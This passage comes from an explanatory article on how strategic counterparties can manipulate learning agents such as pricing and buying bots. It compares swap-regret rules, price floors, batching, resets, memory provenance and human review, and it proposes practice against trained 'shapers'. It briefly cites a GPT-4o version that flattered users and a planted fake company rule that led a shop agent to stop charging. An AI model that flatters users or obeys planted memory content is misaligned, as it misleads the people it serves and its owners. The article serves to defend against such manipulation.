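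Multiplicative weights and many other popular no-regret rules do not meet this standard in some games. To show this, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each rule by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes a shaper can bring about against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. Their example has the same payoffs, up to scale, as the contract in which the principal pays well for 500 rounds and then pays nothing. The agent ends with zero, the worst any principal can do to it, because it can always earn zero by idling.

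Suppose we remove that outcome from the menu. A principal that would have chosen it must now choose another, which is at least as good for the agent. A principal that preferred a different outcome is unaffected. The agent therefore never loses from the change and sometimes gains. The researchers proved that some learning rule produces the shortened menu, so that rule dominates the original one.

If a learning rule has no swap regret, its menu contains only outcomes in which each of the learner's actions is a best reply to what the shaper does while the learner plays that action. This is the smallest menu a no-regret rule can have, so nothing more can be removed from it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that every rule without swap regret is Pareto-optimal. They also found that all these rules have the same menu, so an owner can choose among them by speed and how much computation they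 need.

The smallest menu isn't always best for the learner. In the commission example, both sides earned more because the chance to exploit the learner later made a generous commission worth offering. An owner can keep such outcomes by starting from the smallest menu and adding any outcome that leaves the learner with no ordinary regret and more than its guaranteed minimum. Every rule built this way is also Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality can't identify a single best rule, though it can rule out multiplicative weights in some games.

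### What resistance costs in speed

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the Top-then-Bottom plan fails against a learner without swap regret. Such a learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it plays that action. After the shaper switched to Bottom, the learner would eventually move from Left to Right and start a fresh record. That record would show Mid earning 1 a round, without the 500 losses from the Top phase, so the learner would soon switch to Mid and the shaper would lose 2 a round.

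Separate records take longer to fill. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the number of rounds that standard methods need with N actions. The table applies these formulas to a target of 0.05 a round, with payoffs between 0 and 1. It leaves out constant factors, so it is a better guide to how the numbers of rounds compare than to their exact values.

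| What the rule keeps low | What the learner sees | Formula, with target ε | 3 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | Every action's payoff | ln N / ε² | 440 | 1,800 |
| Swap regret | Every action's payoff | N ln N / ε² | 1,300 | 184,000 |
| Swap regret | Only its own action's payoff | N² ln N / ε² | 4,000 | 18 million |

A seller usually learns only whether its own quote succeeded, so the last row applies. At 100 deals a day, it would need about 40 days with three possible prices and about 500 years with a hundred. These guarantees hold against the worst possible opponent, and a seller would often learn faster. Still, they suggest that a short price list is a defence, although it makes pricing less precise.

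Dagan and colleagues devised a method that depends far less on the number of actions, but the number of rounds it needs grows very quickly as the target gets stricter. For 100 actions and a loose target of 0.2, their general method would take more than 10²⁶ rounds, against about 11,500 for the standard method. It helps when the number of actions is astronomically large. They also proved that no method can avoid both the heavy dependence on the number of actions and the rapid growth in rounds as the target gets stricter.

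Even a small remaining regret can let the shaper gain a lot. Hartline gives a game in which the shaper's Stackelberg value is zero, but the shaper earns 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner would gain only slightly by playing Right instead. If that gain is 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.005 still lets the shaper earn 0.5 a round. Low swap regret therefore protects the learner least when its options have nearly equal payoffs, as when two suppliers' offers differ by a cent.

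Some decisions have a structure that makes learning easier. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) studies a learner that picks a number between 0 and 1. The loss must be convex, which means it never bends downwards, and must not change too abruptly. The paper's algorithm keeps total swap regret to about √T over T rounds, compared with about T^(2/3) for earlier methods. It varies the precision of its choices between rounds, depending on how widely the possible losses are spread. The result suits an agent that decides how much stock to order, if each unit too many or too few costs a fixed amount. It doesn't cover quoting a price to one buyer, because the seller's profit rises with the price and then drops to zero once the price exceeds the buyer's limit.

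Bargaining over many terms is harder. The car sale with ten terms would have nearly 10 million possible packages if each term had five options. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) relies on a lower bound for problems of this kind: in the worst case, and for any realistic number of rounds, average swap regret can't shrink as fast as any fixed power of the number of rounds. Each tenfold increase in rounds would then add less and less protection.

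Games with private information need a different measure of regret. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), in a broad class called polytope games, learning rules with no "profile swap regret" are Pareto-optimal and a shaper cannot manipulate them. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* had earlier given a sufficient condition, but the algorithm for meeting it took exponential time. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* notes that an efficient algorithm for profile swap regret now exists.

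### Cheaper protection in auctions, and a problem with several learners

A bidder can protect itself in auctions without minimising swap regret. The bidder that overpaid after a run of free items kept a separate record for each value an item might have. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* instead has the bidder learn how often to make each bid, always assigning higher bids to higher values. Any no-regret rule, including multiplicative weights, then becomes robust, meaning that in the long run the auctioneer earns no more per round than it would from the best one-off auction, even if it changes the format every round.

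The auctioneer's total excess grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of auctions, compared with T^(3/4) under Braverman and colleagues' rule. Over a million auctions, ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 against about 32,000. The guarantee requires every bidder to learn this way. It also requires that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and that a bid of zero costs nothing, as is usual in practice.

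Outside auctions, several learners can be vulnerable together even if each is well protected alone. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that a marketplace owner dealing with many sellers' algorithms can sometimes gain by varying its behaviour over time, even when no seller has any swap regret. The sequence of play can link the sellers' choices without any communication, for instance if two sellers both choose one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

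Collina and colleagues designed a set of algorithms that prevents this if all the sellers use them. The sellers don't need to know the owner's payoffs, but they must know one another's, which competitors rarely do. They must also compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round. The researchers proved that no fast alternative exists for games in general, unless a family of equilibrium problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

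### Limits the agent cannot unlearn

An owner who can't change the learning rule can restrict what the rule controls. The simplest restriction is a minimum price set in ordinary code, where neither the model nor its notes can alter it. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* have a minimum price of this kind.

Suppose the selling agent with a cost of 4 learns a price for each buyer, and its owner sets a floor of 9. A buyer who values the good at 12 can now teach the agent to charge 9 but not 7, so the seller earns 5 from that buyer instead of 3. An honest buyer who values the good at 8 stops buying, and the seller loses a profit of 3. The floor raises total profit only if there are more than three strategic buyers for every two honest buyers who won't pay 9.

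A price floor would have kept the newsroom's customers from getting goods for free, but a price limit doesn't stop a buying agent from learning to trust a bad supplier. That agent needs a similar rule for checking deliveries, such as counting every large order on arrival whatever the supplier's record.

Freezing an agent's weights, notes and price lists stops counterparties from teaching it anything. But a frozen agent can't react to losses its designers didn't foresee, which let Rocher and colleagues' attacker and the Norwegian day traders keep profiting. Retraining the agent may only give an attacker new weaknesses to find.

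Between these extremes, the owner can keep the agent frozen between updates and have a person approve each one. The reviewer can use information that never enters the agent's score, such as evidence that the buyer who refuses 10 is paying 10 elsewhere, or that most refusals come from one account. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's results is no better than the agent at recognising a strategic refusal. Reviewers may also trust the wrong measure, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

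### One buyer among many

How much one buyer can teach a seller depends on whose refusals go into the same record. Suppose a seller with a cost of 4 learns a single price from all its buyers, each of whom would pay 10 if there were nothing to gain by refusing. If a share s of them refuses 10, that price earns the seller 6(1 − s) per buyer on average. A price of 7 earns 3. The seller therefore comes down only if

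6(1 − s) < 3, which means s > 1/2

If the seller learns a separate price for each buyer, a single buyer can get a discount by refusing, but only for itself. The table compares the two arrangements for 100 buyers. If no one refuses, the seller earns 600 a round in both.

| Buyers who refuse 10 | Profit per round with one price for all | Profit per round with separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540, at a price of 10 | 570 |
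| 40 | 360, at a price of 10 | 480 |
| 51 | 300, at a price of 7 | 447 |
| 100 | 300, at a price of 7 | 300 |

With 40 refusers, the single price holds but the seller earns less than it would with separate prices, because the refusers aren't buying. The refusers have little reason to continue, though, because each gives up 2 a round and gets nothing for it unless enough others join in. Buyers who keep paying 10 would also get the lower price if the price fell, so everyone would rather let others refuse.

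Strategic buyers can pass the threshold of one half without being half of the buyers. Honest buyers who can't afford 10 also count towards it, so if they make up 40 per cent of the market, strategic buyers need only slightly more than 10 per cent. A large customer counts for more if the seller averages over units sold. A buyer can also request quotes it never meant to accept, and it gives up nothing by refusing them. The owner can prevent this by counting each established customer once, however many quotes it requests.

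Small price cuts are also easier to teach. A price of 9 earns 5 per buyer, so the seller prefers it to 10 as soon as more than one sixth of buyers refuse 10. If the seller compares only neighbouring prices, 26 per cent of buyers can lead it down to 7 by refusing prices above 9, then above 8, then above 7. A seller that occasionally retried 10 would find at the second step that 10 still earned 4.44 per buyer, against 4 at a price of 8, and would return to that higher price.

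### Slower updates and resets

Teaching a seller costs the buyer more when the seller waits longer before changing its price. Suppose the seller quotes the refusing buyer 10 for 60 rounds and cuts the price only if 10 has earned it less than 3 a round on average. The buyer must then refuse 31 times, which costs it 62 instead of 10. This still won't deter a patient buyer, which can recover the 62 with 21 purchases at 7.

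If the buyer's value really had fallen to 8, the seller would lose 60 sales worth 3 each, a total of 180, before it reacted, compared with 15 if it had reacted after five refusals. Batching is more useful when each batch mixes many customers, because one buyer's refusals must then outweigh everyone else's purchases. Batching also gives the owner time to examine the data before the agent learns from it.

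Rollback lets an owner undo a lesson after discovering it, but doesn't recover the money already lost. An owner could also reset the price on a schedule, which doesn't require discovering the lesson first. Suppose five refusals bring the price down from 10 to 7. If the seller returned to 10 after every eight rounds, the refusals would be unprofitable, because the buyer would gain 15 from three purchases at 7 but 16 from eight purchases at 10. However, the seller would also lose most of its trade with an honest buyer who values the good at 8. That buyer would purchase in only three of every eight rounds, and the seller would earn 9 from it instead of 24.

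### Records of who taught the agent what

Restoring an old copy of an agent's memory erases good lessons along with bad ones, unless the owner can trace each lesson to its source. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on agents that carry information from one session to the next. For every stored item, they ask where it came from, who may use it, what it may authorise, whether anyone can revise it, whether the owner can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence or an instruction.

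For the note that quotes of 10 fail, a careful system would record which buyer's refusals produced it and apply it only to that buyer. The system would treat the note as evidence about demand, not as a pricing rule, and list every later quote that relied on it. An owner who discovered the bluff could then delete the note and correct those quotes. Without such records, deleting the note may not be enough, because a summary the agent wrote from it can still contain the same claim.

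Few systems offer all this. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or undoing its effects. The researchers call rollback the rarest capability.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conceptual design that checks new information for consistency before the agent stores it permanently, limits who can read it and discards outdated information. The checks take time, and a memory that resists change adapts more slowly to real changes. The checks might have caught the invented company rule that made the newsroom's shop stop charging, if the system had held a list of genuine rules. They would not catch a strategic refusal, because a note that a buyer refused a price of 10 five times is true and contradicts nothing.

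The method for discarding stale notes has a similar gap. Lam and colleagues give each note a relevance of

exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the note successfully, η sets how quickly relevance fades and κ sets the shape of the decline. With κ at 1 and η at 30 days, a note that nobody uses for 30 days falls to 37 per cent. A pricing note that the agent reads every day never falls below about 97 per cent. The lessons that affect most deals would therefore last longest, whether or not they were still true. An owner could instead measure age from the last time the agent tested the lesson, for instance by quoting 10 again.

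### Practising against a shaper

An owner can look for these weaknesses before deployment by training a shaper against one copy of the agent. The owner then compares that copy with another that has dealt only with honest buyers who value the goods as much as the shaper does. Both copies need the same memory, update schedule and limits as the real product. The test should also include a simple script that refuses every price above 7, since it costs almost nothing to run.

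The test needs to last as long as the dealings it represents. An owner who stopped the Top-then-Bottom game after the first phase would have seen nothing wrong. Long tests are expensive. A clean result also shows only that the shapers in the test failed, so a patient counterparty may still discover a plan that the test missed.

### Accepting some exposure

An owner could avoid all these costs by never letting the agent learn from its deals, but would lose information about demand. Suppose all 100 buyers start to refuse a price of 10. If they are bluffing and would soon give in, a seller that learns earns 300 a round when it could have earned 600. If their values have really fallen to 8, a seller that doesn't learn earns nothing when it could have earned 300. Both mistakes cost 300 a round, so the owner should let the agent learn whenever a real fall is more likely than a successful bluff.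 Charging all buyers a single price also strengthens the case for learning, because a bluff then works only if most buyers hold out.

Cooperation can also depend on a learner being open to influence. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner earned more with a shaper that profited from mutual cooperation than two naive learners did when playing each other for the same payoffs. The imitating program in the market game was hard to lead but usually earned little. A partner that always refuses an extortioner's terms gains only if the extortioner gives way.

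One of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proofs suggests how a learner could accept such an arrangement without giving up its protection. The shaper uses its opening moves to signal which outcome it wants, and both sides then follow a fixed schedule that leads there. If the shaper deviates, the learner switches permanently to its protective rule. The salesperson could agree this way to 800 days on a high commission followed by 100 unpaid days, and would switch to the protective rule if the firm stopped paying on day 400.
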